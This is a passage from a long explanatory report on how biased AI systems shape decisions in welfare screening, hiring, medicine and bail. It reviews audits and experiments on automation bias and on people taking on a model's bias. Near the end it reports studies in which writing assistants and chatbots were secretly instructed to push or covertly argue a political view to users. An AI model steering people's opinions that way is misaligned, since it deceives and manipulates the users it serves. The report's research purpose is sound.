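| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
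| Share of applicants with no problem who were flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Most of these measures suggest a bias against non-Dutch applicants, but a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be wrong. The COMPAS dispute involved the same kind of conflict. The city chose to equalise the share of all applicants wrongly flagged, because an investigation can be distressing and may involve a request for bank statements or a home visit.

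Next, the city ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022 and had staff re-examine those it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. People without Dutch citizenship were 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch citizens. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those with a Western one. The caseworkers' existing process was also biased, as they wrongly investigated women more often than men and appeared to wrongly investigate non-Dutch applicants less often than Dutch ones.

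To correct the model, the city gave some training cases more weight than others. Suppose past investigations had found problems with 40 of 100 Western applicants and 60 of 100 non-Western applicants. Counting each of the 40 as 1.25 cases and each of the 60 as about 0.83 makes both totals 50. Among the cases without problems, Western ones count for less and non-Western ones for more, which keeps each group's total at 100. The model can no longer learn from these data that non-Western applicants are more likely to have a problem.

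On the 2021–22 applications, this almost eliminated the gap between Western and non-Western applicants. But it also widened the gap in the share of flags that were wrong and increased the model's existing bias against full-time parents. Still, before the pilot, the City of Amsterdam stated in a public register of algorithms that the model treated groups more equally than existing practice did on almost all sensitive characteristics.

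From June to August 2023, the city used the corrected model on all new applications. This time it wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men. It also led to more investigations and was hardly any better than caseworkers at finding applications with problems. The city announced in November 2023 that it was shelving the project.

The extra investigations probably happened because the model's cutoff was too low for ordinary applicants. More than half of the cases in the training data had problems, whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of welfare recipients. A higher cutoff would have reduced the number of investigations, but it is less clear why the bias reversed. The correction was based on a difference between groups in past investigations. If that difference was smaller among new applicants, the correction would have been too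 large. The pilot lasted only three months, so chance may also have contributed.

The city's test before the pilot was more realistic than most laboratory tests because it used real applications and staff checked the results by hand. Even so, its results did not correctly predict what would happen a year or two later. The city discovered this because it kept measuring after launch. Employers and agencies could do the same for models that passed their first test.

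### What records leave out

Records can show that a system's outcomes differ between groups, but they seldom show why. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, the researchers' own summary of the pymetrics study, says that such tools "increase racial bias". The data do not support that claim, because they include no comparison with how the same employers would have hired without the tool. Bana is more careful in the interview with Smith, where she says the study has no causal evidence. She guesses that behaviour in the games acts as a proxy for race. For example, one game measures willingness to take risks by having people pop balloons, and someone living close to poverty may have learned to be cautious.

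Amsterdam could at first compare the model with its caseworkers, but not during the pilot, when the model replaced them entirely. The city could have kept making the comparison by leaving caseworkers in charge of a random share of applications.

Missing information about race also limits the pymetrics results. Bommasani and colleagues could not test 974 of the 1,746 positions for adverse impact against Black applicants, and they expect the true number of affected positions to be higher than 82. The true percentage could be higher or lower than 10.6%. Positions with enough data tend to have more applicants, which makes a gap of a given size easier to detect.

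A harder problem is that an employer can see whether the people it hired did well, but usually not whether those it rejected would have. If a model wrongly rejects good applicants from one group, the employer's own data will never reveal the mistake, and a model retrained on those data may repeat it. Bana advises employers to let a random subset of applicants past the model and see how they do. In an average pymetrics position, the model rejects about 1,000 people, so letting 5% of them through would add about 50 candidates. If their racial mix matched that of the applicants in the records who stated their race, only four or five would be Black. That is too few to detect a bias in one position, so an employer would have to combine results from many positions or continue the test for years.

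Even these imperfect records are hard to get. A survey of 18 vendors of hiring assessments, published by Brookings, found that the industry rarely discloses details of its methods. The agreement with pymetrics prevented the company from vetoing the findings, but it barred the researchers from sharing the data and required them to delete it when the agreement ended. Other researchers therefore cannot check the analysis without a new agreement. Bommasani and colleagues worry that their results will discourage vendors from sharing data voluntarily. They suggest that legislators consider requiring access, as the EU already does for researchers who study very large online platforms.

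Privacy law need not prevent outsiders from having a system tested on real data. Amsterdam could not legally hand over applicants' records, so journalists wrote their own tests, and the city ran them on the real data and returned only the totals. The process was slow, and the journalists had to trust the city, which could not exactly reproduce some of its earlier results. But they got far more this way than they had elsewhere. Lighthouse Reports had fought for over a year to get similar material in other investigations. Rotterdam told them it had never run code to test whether its welfare model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups, and France's social security agency said it had never audited its model for bias.

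The systems that outsiders can examine are probably not typical. According to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*, Amsterdam was confident it had built a fair system when it released its files, and pymetrics had already published favourable results of its own. An organisation that has never checked for bias, or has checked and found some, has less reason to open its records.

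## What people do when the AI's advice is biased

The records of a deployed system seldom show what its reviewers would have decided without it. Experiments can show this, because researchers control who gets advice and whether it is biased. Wrong or biased advice changed people's decisions in nearly all the experiments that tested it. The effects range from slight to very large, partly because researchers measure influence in different ways.

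### Measuring the influence of advice

The simplest method is to have people decide similar cases with and without advice. If they accept equal shares of two groups on their own but unequal shares when a biased AI advises them, the advice probably caused the difference.

Not every study has a group without advice, though. Some compare people who got wrong advice with people who got correct advice. This measures how much worse people do when the AI is wrong, but people with a faulty AI might still do better than people with no AI. Other studies give everyone the same advice but tell half of them that it came from a human colleague, which measures only the effect of the label "AI".

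Another method is to have people judge cases alone and later with advice, and to count the correct judgements they reverse after wrong advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimates beside the images. An estimate counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum for one kind of DNA test. In 38 of the 560 judgements made with the AI (7%), wrong advice led an expert to abandon a correct answer. In another 29, correct advice led an expert to fix a mistake.

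The 7% is a share of all judgements, including those where wrong advice could not have overturned a correct answer because the AI was right or the expert was wrong from the start. If the AI was wrong in a quarter of the 560 cases and the experts were initially right in 80% of those, they would have had only 112 chances to make this error, and 38 reversals would be a rate of 34%. But estimates of tumour cells vary a lot, so some experts would probably have crossed the 25% line on a second look without any advice. No group repeated the task without the AI, so we don't know how many.

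Counting reversals also misses smaller shifts. For numerical judgements, researchers can calculate the weight a person gives to advice:

weight = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

A pathologist who first estimates 20%, sees the AI's estimate of 40% and settles on 30% has moved halfway towards the AI's estimate, giving the advice a weight of 0.5. If the true figure is 20%, she has also changed a correct judgement to a wrong one.

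The experts in the study gave the AI's estimate a weight of about 0.44, slightly less than they gave their own first estimate. Under a ten-second countdown, the weight they gave the AI's estimate rose from 0.41 to 0.48. Reversals were no more common under time pressure, but the wrong answers were further from the truth.

Giving this much weight to advice can be sensible, and the experts' average error fell from about 14 percentage points to 12. They gave the AI's bad estimates less weight than its good ones, but could not fully disregard them. At a weight of 0.44, an AI that overestimated by 10 points for one group of patients would raise the experts' estimates for that group by about 4 points.

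### Choosing between equally qualified candidates

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested racial bias with usable data from 528 people in the US, recruited through an online platform. In each scenario, participants read a job description and the CVs of five men, then had four minutes to choose three to interview. Two of the men were white and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, depending on the version of the experiment. To make these four about equally qualified, the researchers had other people rate the work histories beforehand and kept the closest matches. The fifth man was clearly unqualified, and the researchers discarded any scenario in which a participant chose him.

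Participants had no AI in the first scenario. In the next three, shown in random order, a simulated AI treated the groups evenly, moderately favoured one, or recommended both qualified men from one group and neither from the other. The moderate preference for white candidates matched the average preference of three real language models in a simulation. The researchers also tested an equally strong preference against white candidates.

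Anyone who chose three of the four qualified men had to take two from one group and one from the other. The table shows how often participants took both white men:

| AI's advice | High-status jobs | Low-status jobs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 49% | 41% |
| Even | 49% | 54% |
| Moderately favours white men | 75% | 70% |
| Moderately favours the other group | 25% | 23% |
| Recommends only white men | 90% | 85% |
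| Recommends only the other group | 9% | 14% |

When the bias was moderate, people's choices were statistically indistinguishable from the AI's recommendations. Their choices differed significantly from the advice only when the bias was severe, and even then they moved most of the way towards it.

The 90% figure means that a white candidate had about a 95% chance of an interview, while an equally qualified candidate from the other group had about a 55% chance. It is not the share of chosen candidates who were white. The impact ratio is 0.58, far below the four-fifths threshold.

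These figures also give an estimate of f, the share of cases in which reviewers follow the AI instead of deciding for themselves. For high-status jobs, participants chose both white men 49% of the time on their own and 90% of the time when the AI recommended only white men, which implies an f of about 0.8. The estimate is the same when the AI had the opposite bias, and it is about 0.7 for low-status jobs. In the earlier example of an AI that accepts 60% of one group and 40% of another, even-handed reviewers with an f of 0.8 would raise the impact ratio only from 0.67 to 0.72.

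However, the design made the AI easy to follow. The candidates were so similar that participants had little reason to prefer one over another, so the recommendation broke the tie. When the AI recommended two men from the same group, a participant who accepted both would have favoured that group whichever man they picked third. To avoid this, they had to reject a well-qualified man the AI had recommended. Participants also saw only one scenario at each level of bias, so they could not notice a pattern over time.

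A low opinion of the AI only partly protected people from its bias. Among people who rated its recommendations as poor, advice against white candidates for high-status jobs still cut the rate of choosing both white men by about 45 percentage points. People who called the recommendations unimportant barely changed their choices when severe bias matched common stereotypes, favouring white men for high-status jobs and other men for low-status ones. When the bias was reversed, their choices shifted by 49 points. Perhaps they found the stereotyped bias easier to recognise, but these results come from an exploratory analysis of small subgroups.

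Half of the participants took an implicit association test before choosing candidates, and the other half took it afterwards. The test measures how quickly people sort words and pictures when, for example, white people and high status share a key. Wilson and colleagues report that taking it first could increase the selection of candidates who did not fit the stereotype for the job by 13%. This finding is weak because, although the effect of test order differed significantly between high-status and low-status jobs, none of the individual comparisons was significant. The shift was also in people's choices overall, so it does not show that the test made them better at resisting a biased AI.

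The simulated AI gave only a yes or no for each candidate, and people might respond differently to scores or explanations. Many participants had little hiring experience, although those with more were no less influenced. The analysis excluded about 15% of the original 2,300 scenarios because a participant chose the unqualified man, and more because of an error in the first wave's recommendations, which left 1,526.

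### Reviewers with preferences of their own

Professionals were much less willing to follow an AI in an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Each made 12 choices between two applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers for five minutes and decided how much of a small loan to return. The professionals saw each applicant's sex, age, nationality, education, income and interview score, and their pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done.

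A third of the professionals decided alone. Another third had a "fair" AI that ignored sex and nationality. The rest had a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men strongly and Germans less so. The researchers warned people with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed both AIs to the same limited extent. Even when the AI graded one applicant two steps higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the AI, even the discriminatory one.

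Although the advice had only a weak influence on each choice, it affected who got the job or the loan. Without AI advice, the professionals favoured women and Germans. The preference for women disappeared with the fair AI and became a preference for men with the generic one. The generic AI also led to discrimination against Italians, while the fair AI did not reduce the bias by nationality.

The professionals had stated their own preferences before making any choices, and these preferences helped to determine when they overrode the AI. Both Germans and Italians, for example, tended to prefer their compatriots. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals overrode the fair AI partly to suit their own discriminatory preferences, and describe this as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to follow automated advice. But those preferences influenced choices about as much with the fair AI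 as with the generic AI or no AI. People who ignore advice and choose whom they like will also appear to override it in favour of their preferred group. The AI did not stop the professionals from discriminating, but there is no sign that it encouraged them to follow their preferences more.

Selective adherence is the tendency to favour advice that fits one's views. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested for it in *Human–AI interactions in public sector decision making* (2023), cited by Gaudeul and colleagues, by giving participants the same advice about people from different groups. Participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance alongside evidence that contradicted it. They were no more likely to follow the prediction when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a human expert, so the study found no sign of automation bias. But they were more inclined to follow a prediction of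 low performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. This also happened with human advice, so selective adherence may have little to do with AI itself.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc did not find selective adherence when they repeated the experiment with Dutch civil servants. They suggest that officials were more alert to such bias because the Netherlands had just had a major scandal over discrimination in childcare benefits, in which an algorithm played a part. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment cannot test it. The evidence for selective adherence is therefore weaker among officials than among the public.

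Some reviewers may recognise a bias and go along with it anyway. In interviews after the Joint Research Centre's experiment, 13 of the professionals described their role as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They also wanted clearer instructions on when to override an AI.

### Harsh and lenient mistakes

A biased system can harm someone by rating her too low or her competitors too high, and reviewers might not correct both mistakes equally. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) studied this with 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw one piece of student work with five answers, a list of which answers were right, and a suggested mark of 5 out of 10. Half of the teachers saw work that deserved an 8, so the suggestion was harsh, and the rest saw work that deserved a 2, so it was lenient. The researchers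 told some teachers that a colleague had given the mark and others that an AI had.

The teachers then gave their own marks. The table shows the average distance from the fair mark, which would be 3 points if every teacher accepted the suggestion:

| Suggested mark | From a colleague | From an AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Too harsh | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| Too lenient | 1.9 | 1.8 |

After adjustment for differences between the teachers, the AI label increased the remaining error for harsh marks by 0.30 points, or 22%. The label made no significant difference for lenient marks. That estimate is imprecise (−0.63 to +0.41 points), but a test that combined both cases found that the label had a larger effect for harsh marks.

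Teachers left roughly half of the error in place whether the suggested mark was said to come from an AI or a colleague, even though they had a list of the right and wrong answers. They left more of the error when the mark was too high than when it was too low. If an AI marked one group of students 3 points too high and another 3 points too low, teachers reviewing the marks this way would reduce the 6-point gap to around 3.4 points, and to about the same if a colleague had made the mistakes. But no teachers marked the work without a suggestion, so it is unclear how much of the remaining error came from the suggested mark.

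Goulas and colleagues suggest that strictness made the AI seem competent, but their evidence is weak. Teachers rated the AI as less able than a human colleague in both cases, although the difference was smaller for harsh marks. They also gave these ratings after choosing their own marks. The label's effect on harsh marks was significant among teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees or felt confident with technology, and close to zero among older teachers and those less confident with technology. The estimates for these groups overlap, but they give no reason to think that people comfortable with technology make better reviewers.

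### Doctors and wrong advice

AI training does not seem to be enough either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training, including how to evaluate a language model's answers critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into the suggestions for three patients. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of the physicians in both groups consulted the suggestions.

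Three doctors who did not know which group a physician was in graded the diagnoses and the reasoning behind them. The average score was 84.9% with error-free suggestions and 73.3% with the flawed ones, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. The share of patients whose main diagnosis was right was 18 points lower in the flawed group. Since half of that group's suggestions were correct, a wrong suggestion probably lowered scores by more than these averages. If the whole loss came from the three patients with wrong suggestions, the score for those patients was about 28 points lower.

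The trial had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether the physicians would have done better without ChatGPT. It also tested errors unrelated to the patients' race or sex, though a single biased suggestion may look like an ordinary mistake.

An experiment with radiologists found much larger effects. As the review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes it, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale and showed them suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%.

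### Experts who give AI too little weight

Reviewers can also make the opposite mistake. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, gave professional radiologists an AI's predictions for some cases and, for others, extra patient information that the AI did not have. The extra information improved their performance, but on average the predictions did not.

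The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight and wrongly treated them as independent of what they knew themselves. An AI and a radiologist who examine the same image often make the same mistake, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two unrelated tests. Someone who overlooks this may become too confident when the AI agrees with her, even if she generally trusts it too little. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that unless radiologists can correct these errors, it is usually best to give each case to either a person or the AI alone, rather than to a person with AI help.

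Radiologists who underweight an AI's advice will pass on less of any bias it has, but they will also benefit less when it is right. An AI with an average effect of zero may still have influenced their decisions, improving some and worsening others.

Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, found physicians more receptive to AI advice. Fifty US physicians watched a video of an actor playing a patient with chest pain. Half saw a white man and half saw a Black woman, both using the same script. The physicians answered four questions about the patient's risk and treatment, then saw GPT-4's advice or asked it for advice, and could change their answers. Average scores rose from 47% to 65% for the white man and from 63% to 80% for the Black woman.

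The AI's advice barely changed the difference between the two patients, which was 16 percentage points before the advice and 15 afterwards. Physicians had done better with the Black woman from the start, contrary to an earlier study that used the same videos. Goh and colleagues suggest that being watched by a researcher may have changed the physicians' behaviour.

The researchers had checked that GPT-4's recommendations did not change with the patient's race or sex, so the experiment did not test how physicians respond to biased advice. The result is sometimes taken as evidence that physicians can use AI without becoming more biased, but it only covers even-handed advice. With 25 physicians in each group and only one medical case, the study could also have missed a moderate change in the gap.

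### Why the results differ

The results differ partly because they are calculated differently. The 7% in the pathology study is a share of all judgements, while the mammogram figures compare cases with wrong advice to cases with right advice. Only 12 of the 50 mammograms had a wrong suggestion, so the accuracy lost across all 50 is about 9% for very experienced radiologists and 14% for inexperienced ones. More than half of the pathology experts had over 15 years of experience, which makes the 9% the closer comparison, so the two studies differ less than they first appear to.

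Expertise in the task explains some of the rest. Experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions better than novices did, and pathologists with more experience gave the AI less weight. It is less clear that familiarity with AI helps, given the results for trained physicians and for teachers who were confident with technology. *What is Human in Judgment?* reports that military cadets accepted wrong advice less often than the public did, and links this to their training in decision-making and AI. It also concludes that reducing automation bias does not automatically reduce algorithm aversion, so an organisation may need to address them separately.

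How easily people can see that the advice is wrong should also matter. Wilson and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach in which an AI's recommendations favoured either German or Turkish candidates. People relied on the AI less once they noticed the bias. But in other studies, being able to see the problem did not guarantee that people corrected it. The Greek teachers could see which answers were right, and the professionals in Italy and Germany knew that the generic AI used sex and nationality.

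The effect of higher stakes is harder to judge because no real patient or student depended on the answers in these experiments. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) cites research in which social accountability reduced automation bias, and other research in which complex tasks and time pressure increased over-reliance. A busy hospital or hiring department combines accountability, complex tasks and time pressure, so laboratory results could overstate or understate how much people there rely on biased advice.

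The strength of people's prior views probably explains much of the contrast between the two hiring experiments. Participants in the American experiment saw four similar CVs and had little reason to prefer any of them, and they followed the AI about 80% of the time for high-status jobs. The AI had much less influence on the European professionals, who had just stated what they were looking for and whose applicants differed in education, income and interview score. The studies also differ in country, pay and the form of the advice, so testing this explanation would require an experiment that varies only how similar the candidates are.

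Reviewers may be least likely to catch a slight hidden bias, because it mostly affects close calls. A recommendation to reject an outstanding candidate would give a reviewer a reason to object, but a recommendation to reject one of two nearly equal candidates would not, even if the AI chose against the same group every time.

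## Whether the bias stays after the AI is gone

An organisation can end a biased AI's influence on its decisions by withdrawing the system if people follow the advice only while it is on the screen. But people who have learned the bias will keep applying it on their own.

Researchers can tell these apart with a two-phase experiment. One group works with a biased AI in the first phase and alone in the second, while a control group works alone throughout. Neither group has AI advice in the second phase, so any remaining difference between them must come from the first group's earlier work with the AI.

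### Repeating the AI's mistake

In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023), participants looked at images of "tissue samples", each made up of 2,500 dark and light cells, and decided whether the patient had a fictitious disease. In one version of the task, a sample was positive if it had more dark cells than light ones. A simulated AI labelled each sample "positive" or "negative". In the first two experiments, it labelled 50 of the 60 samples correctly but mislabelled all ten that had 40% dark cells.

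The first experiment had no second phase. In the second, 100 people worked with the AI and then classified 25 samples alone, while 99 others never had the AI. The third experiment gave the AI to everyone, but 98 people had it in the first phase and 99 in the second. The table shows how often people misclassified the kind of sample that the AI got wrong:

| | First phase | Second phase |
| --- | --- | --- |
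| Experiment 2: AI, then alone | 35% | 18% |
| Experiment 2: alone throughout | 6% | 5% |
| Experiment 3: AI, then alone | 37% | 33% |
| Experiment 3: alone, then AI | 7% | 37% |

People who had not yet seen the AI rarely made this mistake, so the samples were not especially hard. In the second experiment, errors fell by about half once the AI was gone but were still more than three times as common as in the control group. In the third, they hardly fell. Practising alone first did not prevent the bias. Neither did knowing that the AI was fallible, since 81% of participants in the third experiment had noticed mistakes in its advice. Vicente and Matute found in *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026) that a warning can reduce the bias people acquire but does not eliminate it.

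One explanation is that people who had relied on the labels needed time to start looking carefully again. Another is that they had learned a new rule. The AI's answers were consistent with a lower threshold, at which 40% dark cells was enough for a positive result. Someone who had learned that threshold would also call a sample positive if it had equal numbers of dark and light cells, a case the instructions did not cover.

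Vicente and Matute included five of these ambiguous samples in the second phase of experiment 2. People who had used the AI classified 2.9 of them in the direction of its bias, compared with 2.2 in the control group. In experiment 3, the figures were 3.7 for people who had already used the AI and 2.7 for those who had not. This favours the second explanation and means the bias spread to a kind of case the AI had never judged.

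### From people to a model and back

In those experiments, the researchers wrote the bias into the AI. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) instead let a model learn a bias from people and then tested whether it passed the bias on.

Glickman and Sharot first had 50 people look at groups of 12 faces for half a second and judge whether each group was on average more sad or more happy. Half of the groups were more sad, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time. The researchers then trained an image-recognition model on these 5,000 judgements. Given new groups of faces, half of which were again more sad, the model answered "more sad" 65% of the time.

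The model exaggerated the bias because the judgements were noisy. If a model could learn nothing from the faces, and 53 of every 100 labels were "sad", its best strategy would be to answer "sad" every time. That would turn a bias of 3 percentage points into one of 50. This happened when Glickman and Sharot trained the model on random labels with this imbalance. When they used nearly perfect labels with the same imbalance, the bias stayed at 3 points. Hiring decisions are noisy too, so a model trained on them could exaggerate a slight preference in the same way.

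In the last step, 50 new people first judged 150 groups of faces alone and answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time. For each of the next 300 groups, they gave an answer, saw the model's answer and could then change their own. When the model disagreed with them, they switched in 33% of cases.

Participants also judged each face before seeing the model's answer, so they could not have been copying it. These initial answers were "more sad" 56.3% of the time overall, and the share rose from 50.7% in the first block of 50 to 61.4% in the last.

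Another group went through the same procedure with answers from other people and did not become measurably more biased, but those answers were only about 55% "sad", so there was less bias to learn. To separate the effect of the answers from that of their source, Glickman and Sharot also swapped the labels. In the last block, participants answered "sad" 55.3% of the time when the model's answers were labelled as a person's, and 54.6% of the time when people's answers were labelled as an AI's. Both the model's stronger bias and the belief that the answers came from an AI seem to have contributed.

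Glickman and Sharot call this a feedback loop, but they did not train a second model on the newly biased judgements, so they did not show the bias growing from one round to the next. The participants were still using the AI when they gave these answers. Their judgements did not depend on its answer to the current question, but the experiment does not show what they would have done a day after it was gone. Glickman and Sharot say this needs further research.

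In another of their experiments, people estimated what percentage of dots were moving to the right. After working with an algorithm that overestimated by about 25 points, their own estimates were 2.7 points too high, compared with 0.6 at the start. In a longer version, the error reached 5 points. An accurate algorithm improved people's estimates by about as much as the biased one distorted them, but participants thought the accurate one had influenced them more.

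The experiment with an image generator removed the AI before the final test. When asked for photographs of a financial manager, Stable Diffusion produced white men 85% of the time. Participants saw pictures of six real people, a man and a woman from each of three racial groups, and chose who was most likely to be a financial manager. They did this 100 times, looked at some of the generated images, and then repeated the task. The share of choices that went to white men rose from 32.4% to 38.2%. In a control group that saw abstract patterns instead, the share fell from 28.4% to 27.3%.

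The participants knew the images showed financial managers and then answered a question about financial managers, so some may have guessed what the researchers expected. The final test also came right after the images. Still, the bias here came from a widely used product, and people saw each set of images for only a second and a half.

### Opinions

Language models can also influence what people believe while helping them write. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote unaided, while others had a GPT-3-based assistant that suggested how to continue whenever they paused. The assistant had hidden instructions to argue either for or against social media. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) reports that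 people with the assistant were twice as likely to write a paragraph agreeing with it. They were also significantly more likely to agree with it in a survey afterwards, when they were no longer using it.

Williams-Ceci and colleagues found a similar shift in two experiments with 2,582 people (*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*). Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that the topics included the death penalty and voting rights for felons, so the effect extends to questions on which many people have firm views.

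*Reactive Writers* (Bhat, 2026) offers an explanation based on 19 interviews and records of 1,291 writing sessions. Writers read suggestions and decided whether to accept them instead of thinking up ideas. They did not notice any influence and felt in full control, because they could always edit the text. A recruiter who can override every recommendation may feel the same way.

These surveys came soon after the writing task, and the assistants pushed one view persistently. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested a subtler influence over a longer period. They had 3,160 American voters spend four weeks getting used to a chatbot built for the study. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, when the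 subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The other participants had an ordinary chatbot. At the end, some of the people in this second group had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to change their minds.

Eight weeks of covert argument moved support for a basic income of $1,500 a month by about 1 percentage point, a change that was not statistically significant. One open conversation moved it by 21 points. On a more sensitive three-question scale, the covert effect was barely significant, but only about a tenth as large as that of the open conversation.

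Lack of exposure explains part of the difference. The chatbot raised basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered the topic, even after the researchers added features to bring it up more often. But people who encountered the arguments still changed their views much less than those who had the open conversation. A typical covert mention was 54 words, compared with 212 words on the subject in the open conversation.

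Velez and colleagues measured the effect of the open conversation immediately afterwards, so the 21-point effect may not last. Their side experiment gives some idea of how quickly such effects fade. They paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot that was either balanced or favourable towards it. The favourable version shifted opinion by 0.17 standard deviations, of which 0.10 remained three weeks later. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* also found effects lasting up to 21 days, although the conversations there mainly made people less confident in their views.

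### From the laboratory to the workplace

Someone who reviews an AI's recommendations all day cannot avoid them, which makes her more like the participants in the tissue experiment than like the chatbot users. But she may see little of the bias. The simulated AI was wrong about one sample in six, always the same kind of sample and in the same direction. The biases that Arcuschin and colleagues found in language models changed only about three decisions in 100 on average, which may be too few for anyone to learn a pattern from, even unconsciously. People seem more likely to absorb a large bias that affects an easily recognisable type of case.

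The laboratory tasks were also unlike most professional work. Participants had learned the rule for classifying tissue only minutes before they used the AI, whereas an experienced doctor or recruiter has built up standards over years. The unaided phase came right after the assisted one, and nobody told participants which of their answers were wrong. Feedback would probably weaken an inherited bias. A doctor may get some when a later test contradicts a diagnosis, but a recruiter gets almost none about the people she rejected, so the lack of feedback in the laboratory may be fairly realistic for recruiting.

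Few studies have followed professionals for weeks or months to see whether they take on an AI's bias. The closest is a 2024 case study by Kwong and colleagues of a clinic for children with hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidney caused by a blockage. The hospital's own account, SickKids' *Exposure to AI models may improve clinical efficiency and care*, describes a nurse practitioner who read the clinic's ultrasound scans and oversaw an AI model that assessed the same condition. Over time she found she could predict the model's output. In three years, the share of children she sent for an invasive scan fell from 80% to 58%.

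The model was not supposed to affect care during this period because it was in a silent trial, in which software makes predictions about real patients but clinicians do not use them. *The silent trial* describes an earlier silent trial of such a model, in which the researchers hid the predictions from the clinical team to avoid influencing decisions. In the later trial, the nurse practitioner saw the predictions because of her other role.

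The hospital considers the change beneficial and may be right, but this is one person with no comparison group, and other things in the clinic may have changed over the three years. The case makes it plausible that an experienced professional can learn from a model without following its advice, but it does not show that she would learn its errors as readily as its strengths.

### Why inherited bias matters for audits

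*Artificial intelligence in medicine* warns that a model trained on medical data can copy the faults in past human decisions. If doctors picked up some of those faults from an earlier model, a new model trained on their decisions can inherit the earlier model's bias, even if the developers never use that model's output. Deleting the decisions doctors made with the AI's help from the training data would not solve the problem, because their later unaided decisions could carry the bias too.

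Auditors also often judge an AI by comparing its decisions with human ones. Suppose reviewers on their own accept 50% of group A and 50% of group B, while a biased AI accepts 60% and 40%. The AI's gap between the groups is 20 percentage points larger than the reviewers'. If the reviewers then work with the AI for a year and come to accept 54% and 46% when deciding alone, an auditor would find a difference of only 12 points. The AI would appear to have improved, although only the reviewers have changed. If the auditor treats the reviewers' decisions as the correct answers, some of the AI's biased decisions will now count as correct.

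Amsterdam might have made a comparison by leaving caseworkers in charge of a random share of welfare applications, but the same problem could have affected it. The comparison would have needed caseworkers who had not been working with the model's results. Where they exist, outcomes that neither the AI nor its reviewers decide, such as laboratory test results, are a safer standard.

An organisation could also measure the change directly. Di Santi and Florida (2026), in *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems*, note that evaluations rarely track how people's unaided performance changes over time. They propose periodic "AI-off" tests:

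rate of change = (later unaided score − earlier unaided score) / time between the tests

They have tried this only in a computer simulation, and their score measures people's performance, not their bias. To look for inherited bias, an employer could give recruiters matched CVs under different names and use the gap in acceptance rates as the score. The employer would have to run the first test before the recruiters start using the AI, because afterwards their unaided decisions may already reflect its bias.

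## What happens in courts, agencies and police work

In the online hiring experiment, people followed a biased AI about 80% of the time for high-status jobs. Judges follow risk scores much less often. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial in four Utah counties, where judges decided whether to release people after an arrest or set cash bail, which the defendant must pay to leave jail before trial. In about half of the 9,855 cases, the judge saw the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which scores a defendant's risk from age and criminal history and recommends a decision.

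The PSA recommended release for about two thirds of defendants. Judges who did not see the recommendation released 20% of these defendants, and judges who saw it released 28%. That implies that f, the share of cases in which people follow the AI, is only about 0.1. When the PSA advised against release, judges released about 15% of defendants whether or not they saw the recommendation.

Utah judges made these decisions in conditions fairly similar to a laboratory's, working online from a short file with no hearing and no lawyers. They did not change their minds very often, which could be good or bad depending on which recommendations they rejected.

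### Why a recommendation changes decisions

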